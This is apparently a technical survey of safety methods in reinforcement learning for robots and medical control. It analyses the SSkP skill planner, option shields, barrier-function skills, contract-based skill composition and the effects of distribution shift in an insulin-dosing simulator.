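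| Round | Distance of the mean from the start | Remaining spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 2.35 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 2.65 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 2.78 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 2.83 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 2.85 | 0.006 |

Even an unlimited number of rounds would move the mean only 2.87. *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (2016), a tutorial on a related search method, shows the same geometric shrinking on a steady slope and warns that the search may stop too early. The tutorial's method measures the elites' spread around the old mean instead of the new one, which in this example would widen the spread to 1.70 after the first round.

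A simpler planner could draw 512 skills once and take the one with the lowest predicted risk. On average, that skill would lie about 3.0 standard deviations below the policy's mean, slightly further than SSkP gets in six rounds. With 3,072 draws, the number SSkP uses, it would lie about 3.5 below. So when a skill is a single number, any advantage from iterating must come from curved risk surfaces. For example, if the safest skills lie in a narrow region, early rounds can find it and later rounds can search it closely.

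With ten numbers, iterating can also help when risk changes at a constant rate. Suppose risk rises equally with all ten. Keeping the safest eighth narrows the spread of each number only slightly, to about 0.96 of its previous value, because many different combinations give the same risk. SSkP refits each number separately, so the search keeps most of its spread and can keep taking large steps. By this calculation, six rounds move the mean nearly nine standard deviations in the direction of falling risk, while the best of 512 single draws lies about 3.0 standard deviations out.

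Curved surfaces can also trap the search. *Bregman Centroid Guided Cross-Entropy Method* (2025) notes that the plain method often collapses into a local optimum, a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. A common precaution is to mix each new mean and spread with the previous ones. Kroese, Porotsky and Rubinstein, in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Continuous Multi-extremal Optimization*, found that a fixed mixture works well on many problems, but on a standard test function with ten variables it got stuck at a value near 7.5, when the minimum was 0. They solved this by making the spread shrink more slowly as the search goes on. SSkP uses neither technique.

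Kroese and colleagues also found that the starting point hardly matters if the initial spread is wide enough. SSkP takes its initial spread from the policy, so the planner may miss a safer skill that is very different from those the policy is likely to produce.

### Leaving the region with data

The further the search moves from the policy's usual skills, the less training data there is to support the predicted risk. The policy would draw a skill more than three standard deviations out in a given direction only about once in 740 draws, and almost never one nine standard deviations out. In the predictor's training data, recorded states are paired with skills from the skill prior, and a penalty keeps the policy fairly close to that prior. The penalty does not apply to the planner, which can pick a skill far from both the policy's usual skills and the prior. A low predicted risk for such a skill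 may only mean that the network has extrapolated beyond its data. The decoder may also turn the skill into movements unlike any in the recordings.

Taking the best of 512 single draws has the same weakness, because it picks an extreme candidate. Both searches also favour skills whose risk the predictor underestimates.

Online training can correct some of these errors, but only after a skill that seemed safe has led to a fall. Training could also move the policy away from the prior. If the planner's skills earn good reward, the policy shifts towards them, and the next search starts from there and moves further still. The penalty for leaving the prior limits this drift.

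How often a search leaves the training data depends heavily on the planner. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block. The planners had to hold each action for five steps, much as SSkP commits to a whole skill. With a planner that executes a single sampled plan, 35.4% of the movements were outside the range of the training data, and holding actions made the robot succeed less often. With a cross-entropy planner, 0.7% were outside that range. Zhang and Guo report no such figure for SSkP, which combines a cross-entropy search with a single sample at the end.

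A designer can discourage such plans by changing the score that the planner minimises. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) adds a term based on how poorly a network trained on familiar data reconstructs the predicted states, so unfamiliar plans get worse scores. SSkP could do something similar by penalising skills for their distance from the prior.

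Unfamiliarity is a poor substitute for risk, though. In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) tested several danger signals on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among fixed and moving obstacles, using the same planner and motion models throughout. With no danger signal, the robot collided in 26% of 200 episodes. Penalising plans about which the motion models disagreed raised the collision rate to 34%, because the models were often uncertain in places that had little to do with obstacles. Penalising plans that a learned collision predictor rated as dangerous lowered it to 14%. These results suggest adding a novelty term to SSkP's predictor rather than replacing the predictor with one.

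### A search that ignores reward

SSkP's planner minimises predicted risk alone. It ranks the candidates by risk and ignores the size of the differences, so risks of 0.0001 and 0.0002 have the same effect as risks of 0.1 and 0.9. In the example with a single number, the planner moves the skill by 2.85 standard deviations even if every candidate is safe enough. Srinivasan and colleagues' method instead keeps the policy's choice when its predicted risk is within a threshold.

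Reward affects the search only through the starting distribution. The policy learns which skills earn reward, and the planner moves away from them by a distance proportional to the policy's spread. If training narrows that spread to a tenth and the slope of the predicted risk is constant, the planner moves the skill only a tenth as far. The protection can therefore weaken as the spread narrows, even if the danger stays the same.

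In the two-route example, if the policy often proposes both routes and the predictor is accurate, the planner picks the long route nearly every time. The robot then earns about 6 per crossing, although it could earn 7.78 within the owner's limit. If the policy also proposes standing still, the planner will pick that, and the robot will earn nothing. But if the policy has come to propose the short route almost every time, there may be no long-route candidates among the 512, in which case the robot will fall on 10% of crossings. The owner's limit of 0.05 falls per crossing does not affect any of these outcomes.

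The planner has no risk threshold either. Even if the safest candidate has a predicted risk of 90%, the robot carries out a similar skill, because SSkP has no recovery policy and no option to stop. Zhang and Guo describe the search as a heuristic and prove no bound on the number of violations.

*Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) includes both safety and reward in the search. The planner simulates each candidate sequence of actions with several learned models of the robot's motion and, for each step, uses the highest cost that any model predicts. It discards candidates with predicted violations and keeps the remaining ones with the highest reward. If every candidate has a predicted violation, it keeps those with the lowest predicted cost. The paper reports far fewer violations in Safety Gym than with the methods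 it compares.

SSkP can't simulate reward because it has no model of the robot's motion, but its critics already estimate the return from each skill. A planner could use those estimates to rank the skills below a chosen risk threshold. Wang instead adds a weighted risk to the robot's predicted distance from its goal. Raising the weight on the collision predictor from 1 to 5 lowered collisions only from 16% to 14%. Wang recommends the smallest weight that meets the safety target, because a larger one can keep the robot from reaching its goal.

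### Results on four simulated robots

Zhang and Guo tested SSkP on four robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. A violation occurred when the four-legged Ant or the one-legged Hopper toppled over, or when the head of the Cheetah or the Humanoid hit the ground. Each method trained online for one million steps, in five runs. The baselines were Recovery RL, SMBPO and Xu and colleagues' constraints-penalized Q-learning (CPQ).

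The main results use this score:

score = 1,000 × (total reward / number of steps) / number of violations

Higher is better. The table gives average scores with the spread between runs:

| Robot | SSkP | SMBPO | Recovery RL | CPQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 23.54 ± 15.96 | 28.68 ± 16.74 | 13.12 ± 13.20 | 11.80 ± 2.17 |
| Cheetah | 173.72 ± 28.66 | 147.00 ± 37.63 | 146.30 ± 21.98 | 92.25 ± 44.68 |
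| Hopper | 8.86 ± 1.93 | 5.74 ± 1.15 | 7.10 ± 1.91 | 6.21 ± 0.71 |
| Humanoid | 0.72 ± 0.34 | 0.69 ± 0.10 | 0.71 ± 0.24 | 0.38 ± 0.05 |

SSkP has the highest average on three robots and comes second to SMBPO on Ant. Its leads over the next best method are small compared with the variation between runs. If the ± figures are standard deviations, chance alone would typically produce a gap between two five-run averages of about 21 in Cheetah, where SSkP leads by 27, and 1.2 in Hopper, where it leads by 1.8. The Humanoid lead of 0.01 is negligible. The evidence that SSkP beats CPQ is much stronger, especially in Cheetah and Hopper.

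The number of runs is also uncertain. In the preprint, Zhang and Guo gave the same 16 averages, to two decimal places, but described them as averages over three runs. Two more runs would almost certainly have changed some of them, so one of the two descriptions is probably wrong. With three runs, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 27 in Cheetah, as large as SSkP's lead.

### What the score leaves out

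Like the ratio of successes to violations in the Recovery RL paper, this score does not show how often the robot falls, so an owner could not use it to check whether the robot stays within a limit on falls. The score also depends on the length of training. If reward and falls continue at a constant rate, doubling the number of steps halves the score.

Averaging the score over runs gives a lot of weight to runs with few violations. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step in two runs and falls 20 times in one and 100 times in the other. The scores are 50 and 10, which average 30. A score computed from the average number of falls, 60, would be about 17. This weighting may partly explain the wide deviations in Ant.

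On Ant, SMBPO has the highest score, although Zhang and Guo write that it failed to learn a good policy there, as the reward curves show. SSkP earned more reward but scored lower, so it almost certainly had more violations than SMBPO.

Zhang and Guo also plot reward and violations separately over the million steps. CPQ had the fewest violations but earned very little reward. In Cheetah, Hopper and Humanoid, SSkP had about as many violations as the next best method other than CPQ. SSkP's reward rose faster on every robot except Cheetah, where it was about level with Recovery RL and SMBPO. Much of SSkP's advantage in the combined score therefore comes from higher reward rather than fewer violations.

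The comparison's use of recordings may also favour SSkP. SSkP, Recovery RL and CPQ all learned from the same recordings before online training, but Zhang and Guo do not mention giving the recordings to SMBPO. Recovery RL normally relies on violations that people cause on purpose, but here its recordings came from a well-trained agent and probably contained few violations. Xu and colleagues designed CPQ to learn from recordings alone, so it was not meant for a million steps of online training.

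All these figures come from training. Zhang and Guo do not report how often the trained robots fall in a separate test, with or without the planner. The policy may depend on the planner, as a shielded policy can depend on its shield, because during training the robot always carries out the planner's choice instead of the policy's.

### Removing parts of the method

To find out which parts matter, Zhang and Guo trained two reduced versions on Ant and Hopper. One draws 512 skills from the policy in a single round and uses the skill with the lowest predicted risk. The other has no predictor or planner and uses whichever learned skill the policy chooses.

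The full method did best on both robots, with substantially more reward and fewer violations than the single-batch version. In Hopper, the single-batch version improved faster briefly early in training, then declined. The version without the predictor performed much worse still. This is reasonable evidence that predicting risk helps, since the versions with and without the predictor had the same skills.

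The evidence for iterating is weaker, because the full method also scores six times as many candidates. A fair test would let the simpler planner draw 3,072 skills at once. In the example with a single number, that planner would find a lower-risk skill than SSkP does. But with ten numbers and a steady slope, it would reach only about 3.5 standard deviations, while SSkP would reach nearly nine, so iterating could well help. Zhang and Guo also do not test the method with a predictor trained on an ordinary loss, so these experiments do not show whether positive-unlabelled learning helps.

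In another experiment, Zhang and Guo tracked predicted risk during the search. Once every 100 searches, they recorded the average for all 512 candidates, the average for the best 64 and the lowest single value. All three fell from round to round on every robot. They levelled off at low values within four rounds in Ant and Cheetah but took longer in Hopper. In Humanoid they also fell substantially.

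These curves show that the search minimises the predictor's output, as designed. They would look much the same if the planner had found skills whose danger the predictor had missed. A more informative test would group the skills the robot carried out by predicted risk and count how many in each group led to a fall. Wang recommends a similar check before deployment. On the measure used in that study, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the collision predictor scored 0.97 and the disagreement between motion models scored 0.60.

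Even if SSkP's predictor did well on such a test, the remaining falls could still come from a search that missed safer skills. Yin and colleagues separate search errors from model errors by changing only the planner. If a better search avoids a failure with the same model and the same number of evaluations, they attribute that failure to the original search. In their tests of three models on three tasks, a better search cut failures from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes, so the original search accounted for at least 55% of them. The same test on SSkP would keep the predictor fixed, give each planner 3,072 predictions per skill and count the falls.

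## Plans made of several skills

SSkP chooses one skill at a time, but a robot usually needs many skills in a row to finish a task. Small risks add up over such a plan, and a skill that is safe on its own can leave the robot in a state where the next one is dangerous.

### How risk builds up

If each skill in a plan is safe with probability 99%, given that all the earlier ones were, a plan of n skills is safe with probability 0.99ⁿ. That is about 90% for ten skills and 37% for a hundred. The skills do not have to be independent, because each 99% is already conditional on the earlier skills being safe.

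A designer usually has to work in the other direction, from a limit on the whole plan to a limit on each skill. The union bound, or Boole's inequality, is the rule that the probability of at least one of several events happening is never more than the sum of their probabilities. A plan of ten skills therefore stays within a total risk of 5% if each skill has a risk of at most 0.5%. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses this rule to divide a risk budget among a controller's constraints, and the shares need not be equal. If one of the ten skills crosses ice and its risk cannot be reduced below 3%, the other nine can share the remaining 2%, or about 0.22% each.

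The rule is slightly too strict because it counts a run with two violations twice. This overcounting matters little when the budget is small. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) estimates that a budget of 1% gives a true failure probability of about 0.99%.

Testing each skill separately can overestimate how often the whole plan succeeds. Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm in three skills: reaching for a cube, grasping it and lifting it. Tested separately, the skills succeeded 97.8%, 94.0% and 98.7% of the time, which would give the chain a success rate of about 91%. In 450 runs of the whole chain, the rates were 95.6%, 91.2% and 98.5%, each given that the previous skill had succeeded, and the arm lifted the cube in 86% of runs. Reaching comes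 first and its success rate also fell, so poor hand-overs between skills cannot explain the whole gap. Adding a fourth skill, placing the cube on another one, lowered the success rate to 72%. These figures count task failures, most of which would harm nobody, but rates of constraint violation combine across skills in the same way.

### The hand-over problem

Suppose a robot can be in three states: at the start, on a ledge or at the goal.

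| State | Skill | Chance of a fall | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Hop | 0.5% | Ledge |
| Start | Walk round | 2% | Goal |
| Ledge | Any | 40% | Goal |

A plan that begins with the hop has a total risk of 1 − 0.995 × 0.6, or about 40%, compared with 2% for walking round, even though the hop itself has only a quarter of the risk of walking. In the graded sense that Thomas and colleagues suggest, the ledge is irrecoverable at level 0.4.

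SSkP would choose the hop if its predictor were accurate, because its planner scores only the next skill. Zhang and Guo's ten-step labels would not prevent this. If the robot falls three steps after a ten-step hop ends, the labels mark the last seven states of the hop as dangerous, but not the state in which the robot chose to hop.

The problem also occurs on physical robots. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid On-Robot Learning for Dynamic Manipulation Skills*, taught a two-armed robot to juggle three balls. A throw can respect all the arm's limits and still leave a joint moving towards the end of its range too fast to stop. They therefore computed a "mutually reachable set" in advance, which restricts the robot to throws and catches that leave a safe next movement available. The robot was allowed to drop balls during practice, but not to make movements that could damage the arm.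 In each of five trials, it learned the basic pattern by its eighth attempt.

Another approach matches the end of each skill to the start of the next. *Discovering Temporal Structure* describes skills as funnels that bring a robot from many starting states to a few final ones, so a designer can chain two skills if the first ends in states from which the second can start. Nouri and colleagues do something similar in training by running each finished manipulation skill 500 times, saving the states in which it succeeded and training the next skill from those states. This helps when the next skill only needs more training, but it would not help on the ledge, where every skill is dangerous, because it does not teach the robot to avoid going there.

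A planner can also score the whole sequence. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) looks for the sequence most likely to fulfil the instruction with every skill succeeding. Walking round scores much higher than the hop by this measure. However, the planner has to predict where each skill will end, and SSkP would need a model of the robot's motion to do that. The number of possible sequences also grows quickly with the length of the plan.

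### Probabilistic Option Shielding

The shield by Ascari and colleagues rates a whole option by the expected product of the safety probabilities that logical rules give its steps. An agent can learn this value without a model of the environment because it satisfies a recursion:

P(safe|s, o) = E[ P(safe|s, a) · ( βₒ(s′) + (1 − βₒ(s′)) · P(safe|s′, o) ) ]

Here a is the action that option o takes in state s, s′ is the next state, and βₒ(s′) is the probability that the option stops there. If the option stops, the large bracket equals 1 and only the current step counts. If it continues, the safety of the current step is multiplied by the safety of the remaining steps.

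After each step, the algorithm computes a target y from the critic's current estimate P̂ and moves the estimate towards it, with step size η:

y = P(safe|s, a) · ( βₒ(s′) + (1 − βₒ(s′)) · P̂(safe|s′, o) )

P̂(safe|s, o) ← P̂(safe|s, o) + η( y − P̂(safe|s, o) )

For example, suppose an option has three steps with safety probabilities of 1, 0.9 and 0.99. The target for the last step is 0.99, because the option then stops. Once that estimate is accurate, the target for the second step is 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891, and the target for the first step later becomes 1 × 0.891 = 0.891. So when the agent chooses the option, the estimate already includes the danger of the second and third steps.

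Ascari and colleagues prove that if every option stops within N steps, the recursion has exactly one solution, and applying it N times reaches that solution from any initial guess. This is because the guess affects the result only while the option is still running. The theorem applies when the recursion is calculated exactly, so it does not guarantee that a neural network trained on samples is accurate. It also does not limit the number of violations.

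The shield then reweights the policy's options by these values, as Yang and colleagues do with single actions. In the three-state example, if the policy chooses between hopping and walking with equal probability, the shield raises the probability of the hop to 0.995 / (0.995 + 0.98), or 50.4%, which makes the more dangerous plan slightly more likely. On the ledge, it leaves the probabilities unchanged because every option is equally risky.

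This happens because the recursion uses a value of 1 when an option stops, which treats everything afterwards as safe. A designer could replace the 1 with the probability that the rest of the plan is safe. The hop would then have a value of 0.995 × 0.6 = 0.597, and its probability would fall to 38%. But the designer would have to update the estimate whenever the policy changed. The policy can also learn to avoid the ledge from reward alone, because a fall ends the episode before the robot reaches the goal, but it learns this only after some falls.

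The tests used two maps of a simulated city, with ten runs of 500,000 steps for each method. On the larger map, the agent had to avoid a military zone and, during school time, pedestrians on the shortest route. On the smaller one, there was a 30% chance at each step that the agent would repeat its previous move. The table shows how much the shield reduced violations:

| Map and comparison | Critic trained during the task | Critic trained beforehand |
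|---|---|---|
| Larger map, Lagrangian method | 83% | almost 100% |
| Smaller map, Lagrangian method | 80% | 99% |
| Smaller map, shield on single actions | 75% | 98% |

In tuning runs on the larger map, the Lagrangian method had about 770 violations, so an 83% reduction would still leave roughly 130. The single-action shield had few violations there, but its agent never learned to reach the goal.

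The totals cover only the 500,000 steps in which the policy learned its task. Ascari and colleagues don't report how many violations occurred while the critic was trained beforehand, so "almost 100%" may leave out many of the violations during learning. Training the critic need not cause violations, though. If the next step is certainly unsafe according to the rules, the target is zero whatever happens afterwards, so the robot could stop before taking that step.

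This depends on the rules being correct and the sensors being free of noise, as the tests assumed. The researchers also wrote the four options by hand, one for each direction. On the smaller map, switching between even these simple options can cause a problem, because an agent that arrives at an intersection moving up and chooses "left" may first slide another cell upwards. The critic receives the agent's position and whether it is school time, but not the agent's previous move, so it can only average over the ways the agent might have arrived.

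### Skills with their own constraints

A designer can instead build the safety requirement into each skill. *HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025) does this for groups of vehicles that learn to share a road. Each skill has seven parts: a set of start states, a set of end states, a time limit, a stopping function, a reward, a policy and a set of constraints that must hold throughout the skill's run.

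They enforce the constraints with control barrier functions. A function b(s) measures the safety margin, such as the distance to the car ahead minus the required gap, and the state is safe as long as b is not negative. The vehicle may take only actions that satisfy:

db/dt ≥ −k · b(s)

The constant k limits how quickly the margin may shrink. With k = 0.5 per second, a margin of 10 m may shrink by at most 5 m per second, and a margin of 1 m by at most 0.5 m per second. After t seconds, the margin is at least e^(−kt) times its initial value, so it never falls below zero. Steering and braking often affect the margin only indirectly, by changing the vehicle's speed or direction. The method then uses a higher-order version, which also limits how fast the margin's rate of change may worsen.

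At each time step, the vehicle chooses its action by solving a small optimisation problem:

minimise aᵀHa + Fᵀa + w · e

The barrier conditions for all nearby vehicles and obstacles are strict. A softer condition steers the vehicle towards the skill's target, such as a higher speed, and lets it miss this target by an amount e, with a penalty weighted by w. A neural network sets H, F and the constants in the barrier conditions. Training therefore changes how the vehicle drives within the constraints, which apply even when the network is untrained. A second policy chooses between five skills: cruising, speeding up, slowing down and changing lane to the left or right.

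This design addresses the hand-over problem because all the skills share the same constraints, so a vehicle that satisfies them at the end of one skill also satisfies them at the start of the next. The vehicle also needs an action that will keep them satisfied. The car 30 m from the obstacle has no such action left, even though it has not hit anything yet. A true control barrier function excludes these states by definition, while a simple minimum distance does not.

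Ahmad and colleagues prove that vehicles remain safe if the constraints hold when they first apply and the actions always satisfy the barrier conditions. The proof assumes that such actions exist, including when a vehicle has to satisfy several conditions at once. It also requires accurate equations of motion. In the road tests, the constraints used a simplified car model, while a physics engine moved the simulated vehicles.

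The results were still very good. The table shows the share of vehicles that reached their destinations, averaged over five runs:

| Road layout | Best comparison method | Constrained skills | Constrained skills chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 48% | 99% | 94% |
| Intersection | 73% | 97% | 86% |
| Roundabout | 85% | 99% | 68% |
| Bottleneck | 75% | 99% | 65% |
| Tollgate | 11% | 99% | 91% |

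The comparison methods had neither strict constraints nor a model of the car's motion, so the test does not show how much the skills contributed. Replacing the barrier-based controller with a standard one without barriers cut the success rate to 14% at the intersection and zero elsewhere, which suggests that much of the method's success came from the constraints.

The last column is harder to interpret. If the barriers kept vehicles safe whichever skills they chose, random choices should cause delays but no crashes. But vehicles that ran out of time also counted as failures, so the success rate does not show whether any vehicles crashed.

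### Composition by contract

In *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Neary, Verginis and colleagues (2021) give every skill a contract that requires it to reach an exit set within T steps, with probability at least p, from every state in its entry set. Each skill's exit set must lie either entirely inside or entirely outside another skill's entry set. A skill that reaches its exit set within the time limit therefore always leaves the robot in the next skill's entry set.

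A simple model of the plan then has one state for each hand-over point and one for failure. A skill leads to the next hand-over point with probability p and to failure otherwise. Neary and colleagues prove that if every skill meets its contract, the real probability of completing the task is at least as high as in this model. In the three-state example, no skill that starts on the ledge can guarantee more than a 60% chance of success, so the hop has a 59.7% chance of completing the task in the model, and the planner selects walking instead.

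The model can also be used to set requirements for each skill. Given a target for the whole task, such as 95%, an optimisation program searches for the smallest values of p that allow some plan to meet it. The program resembles the linear one for constrained Markov decision processes, with the expected number of uses of each skill in place of visit counts. It is harder to solve because the success probabilities are also unknown, so some of the variables are multiplied together.

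Training alternates with planning:

1. The program sets a required probability for each skill.
2. The algorithm trains the skill that is furthest below its requirement.
3. It estimates that skill's success rate from 300 runs.
4. If a skill has used up its training budget, the algorithm treats its current success rate as the best it can do.
5. The program sets new requirements, and the cycle repeats until the plan meets the target or no plan can.

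Neary and colleagues tested this on a maze with 12 skills, where each action had a 10% chance of going wrong and touching lava meant failure. The target was a 95% overall success rate. The algorithm first chose the shortest route, which needed only four skills. One of them, crossing a lava room, needed a success rate of about 97% but never exceeded 88%. After 800,000 training steps in total, the algorithm switched to a longer route with five skills at about 99% each, for an overall success rate of 0.99⁵, or 95.1%. It never trained the skills it did not need. Training took less than two million steps, compared with about 30 million for a single policy, although the researchers note that the single policy did not have the entry and exit sets.

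In a second version, a ball rolled through the maze. A skill was complete only when the ball was within half a metre of the hand-over point and moving at no more than half a metre per second. Without the speed condition, a skill could have met its contract by sending the ball into the next room too fast to control.

The theorem's guarantee is only as reliable as the estimates of p. Three failures in 300 runs suggest a success rate of 99%, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as low as about 97.4%. If all five skills had that rate, the plan would succeed only 88% of the time. The runs also start from randomly chosen entry states, but the contract has to hold from the worst one. If one entry state in 50 were like the ledge, with a 40% risk, it would lower the average success rate by less than one percentage point. Neary and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are rough, though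 in the maze the model's predictions closely matched the measured success rate.

Formal proofs can replace these estimates in some systems. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023), each neural policy comes with a mathematical certificate that proves a minimum probability of reaching its target while avoiding unsafe states. The method combines these certificates into a guarantee for the whole task.

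Contracts also make skills reusable. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to agents that see only camera images of their immediate surroundings. In one test, the algorithm correctly predicted that a new combination of existing skills would meet its target in a new task, before the agent had taken any steps in that task.

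Later work applies related ideas to reward and to groups of agents. In *Realizable Abstractions*, Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti (2025) define conditions under which a plan in a simplified model translates into a nearly optimal policy in the full environment. They compute the options this requires by solving constrained Markov decision processes, but their guarantee concerns reward. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (2026) covers contracts for teams of different kinds of agents.

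*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each agent an obligation it must meet as long as all the others meet theirs. For example, two robots in a narrow corridor could each be required to keep to the right, and each could then move without checking what the other plans to do. In a sequence of skills, each contract relies only on the skills before it, but these agents act at the same time and their obligations depend on one another. If one robot drifts to the left, the other's guarantee no longer holds either.

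## When deployment differs from training

The protections described so far depend on information gathered before deployment, such as a policy's average cost, recorded falls, a model of the environment or a skill's success rate. Once deployed, a robot may carry a heavier load, work in a different building or have a worn sensor. Researchers call such a difference between training and deployment conditions distribution shift. Whether a protection still works depends on what has changed.

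### Four kinds of shift

When the dynamics change, the same action in the same state has different results. Suppose someone polishes the floor on the short route, and the chance of a fall there rises from 10% to 20%. A robot that still takes this route on 4/9 of its crossings now falls on 9.4% of all crossings, almost twice the owner's limit. During training, the Lagrange multiplier would have risen in response, but it has no effect on a finished policy.

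A risk predictor can underestimate risk when conditions differ from those in training. A car that needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s on a dry road needs 80 m if a wet road halves its braking, so a predictor trained on dry roads could rate a 60 m gap as safe. A fixed skill sends the same ten motor commands on any floor, and errors build up until the skill ends.

A probabilistic shield can fail even if only the probabilities of outcomes change. A worst-case shield is less sensitive because it considers only which outcomes are possible. On the icy grid, it protects the robot equally well whether moves on the ice fail one time in ten or every other time. But if cell A1 freezes too, the shield still lets the robot enter it, and the robot may slide from there through A2 and A3 to the stairwell.

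New starting states can cause a limit to be exceeded even if the dynamics stay the same. If every crossing in the earlier example began on the wet floor, instead of half of them, the overall fall rate would double from 5% to 10%. A risk predictor may have no data on the new states, and a skill may start from a position that is missing from its recordings. The worst-case shield's guarantee holds from any state in its winning region, but if the robot starts outside that region, for example at A2, the shield cannot provide a safe action.

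All of these protections can fail at once if the cost function omits a hazard, such as the robot hitting the vase. The policy stays within its cost limit even when the robot hits the vase, the risk predictor gets no positive examples of such collisions, the shield's specification does not forbid them, and recorded skills avoid the vase only by chance.

A robot with a faulty sensor acts on the wrong state. The shield on the icy grid allows "up" in B1 and blocks it in B2, so a robot in B2 whose sensor reports B1 can step onto the ice. A policy or risk predictor can likewise give an output that is correct for the reported state but wrong for the real one. Sensor errors don't affect a skill that runs without feedback once it has started, but a false reading can cause the robot to start the wrong skill.

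The diabetes simulator built by Kwon and colleagues includes such errors. Its glucose sensor can drift by up to 10%, and the simulator rejects insulin doses when the sensor reads below 70 mg/dL. If the sensor reads 10% too high, a patient at 66 mg/dL appears to be at about 73 and can still receive insulin.

### Eight algorithms on unseen patients

Kwon and colleagues used this simulator to test whether policies trained under a cost limit stay safe when the dynamics change. Every five minutes, a policy can recommend insulin, a meal or both. Patients differ in how quickly they absorb food and how strongly they respond to insulin, and the policy cannot observe these traits directly.

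The researchers trained eight algorithms, including CPO and several Lagrangian methods such as PPO-Lagrangian, on simulated patients. The patients were children, adolescents and adults with type 1 diabetes, type 2 with an insulin pump or type 2 without one. The researchers trained each policy on one patient, then tested it for seven simulated days on the nine others in the same group, with no further learning.

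In the table, time in range is the share of time that blood sugar is between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The risk index is zero near 112 mg/dL, about 7.7 at either edge of the range, and higher outside it.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patients | Time in range, unseen patients | Risk index, training patients | Risk index, unseen patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
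| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

The first seven algorithms met two clinical targets on the training patients, time in the healthy range above 80% and a risk index below 5, but all seven missed both on the unseen patients. With CPO, time in range fell by about two and a half hours a day. PCPO had already failed on the patients it trained on, so its result provides little evidence about transfer.

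The tests used different patients from training and lasted seven days instead of one. But Kwon and colleagues also report seven-day results for the training patients, so the gap in the table probably comes from the change of patients.

Part of the gap could still arise because the unseen patients are harder to treat. Each group had only one training patient, who may respond more predictably than the other nine. Training a policy directly on each unseen patient would show how much better the treatment could have been.

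### A shield that predicts blood sugar

To reduce the gap, Kwon and colleagues added a shield that works with any of these policies and needs no retraining of the policy:

1. The shield takes the insulin doses that the policy rates most likely and pairs each with every available meal size.
2. A neural network predicts the patient's blood sugar over the next two hours for each pair. The network combines several learned patterns of change, with weights fitted to the patient's own recent data.
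3. The shield flags a pair if the predicted level drops below 80 mg/dL or rises above a threshold set somewhat below 180.
4. It makes flagged pairs less likely by subtracting a fixed penalty from the logarithm of their probability and rescaling.

Below 60 mg/dL, a separate rule strongly favours emergency carbohydrates and discourages insulin, whatever the network predicts.

The table shows how many percentage points the shield added to time in range:

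| Algorithm | Type 1 | Type 2 with pump | Type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| CRPO | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |
| PCPO | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |

With the shield, CPO kept type 2 patients who use a pump in range about 95% of the time, so the shortfall in that group was largely avoidable. The gain of 11.8 points for CRPO is less certain. The reported spread between CRPO runs is exactly zero on every measure, which three separately trained policies would almost never produce, so the figure may come from a single run.

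The shield did little for PCPO because it can only reweight the actions that a policy proposes. In patients without a pump, the shield also made blood sugar less steady under three algorithms, including PPO-Lagrangian. Kwon and colleagues suggest that this happened because emergency meals raise blood sugar suddenly.

The researchers also tested a shield with fixed rules, similar to those in commercial insulin pumps. For example, it blocks insulin when blood sugar is below 100 mg/dL and falling. These are the results for CPO on unseen patients with type 1 diabetes:

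| Shield | Time in range | Low blood sugar events | High blood sugar events | Risk index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 12.4% | 0.3% | 4.8 |
| Fixed rules | 82.7% | 1.8% | 7.1% | 6.0 |
| Predictive | 86.9% | 5.5% | 0.2% | 3.2 |

The predictive shield gave better overall control, but the fixed rules prevented more episodes of low blood sugar in 21 of the 24 combinations of algorithm and diabetes type. Low blood sugar is the more immediate danger, and a doctor whose priority was to limit it might prefer the fixed rules, even though patients would spend more time with high blood sugar.

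The predictive shield also needs far more computation, which increased the running time of the PPO-Lagrangian tests from about 11 seconds to 434. This matters little when decisions are five minutes apart, but it could rule out the design for a robot that makes ten decisions per second.

### What the shield's theorem assumes

Kwon and colleagues prove a guarantee against low blood sugar. They assume that, with probability at least 1 − α, the network never overestimates the patient's level by more than 10 mg/dL during the next two hours. An action passes the check only if its predicted minimum is at least 80 mg/dL, so with the same probability the true level stays at or above 70 mg/dL.

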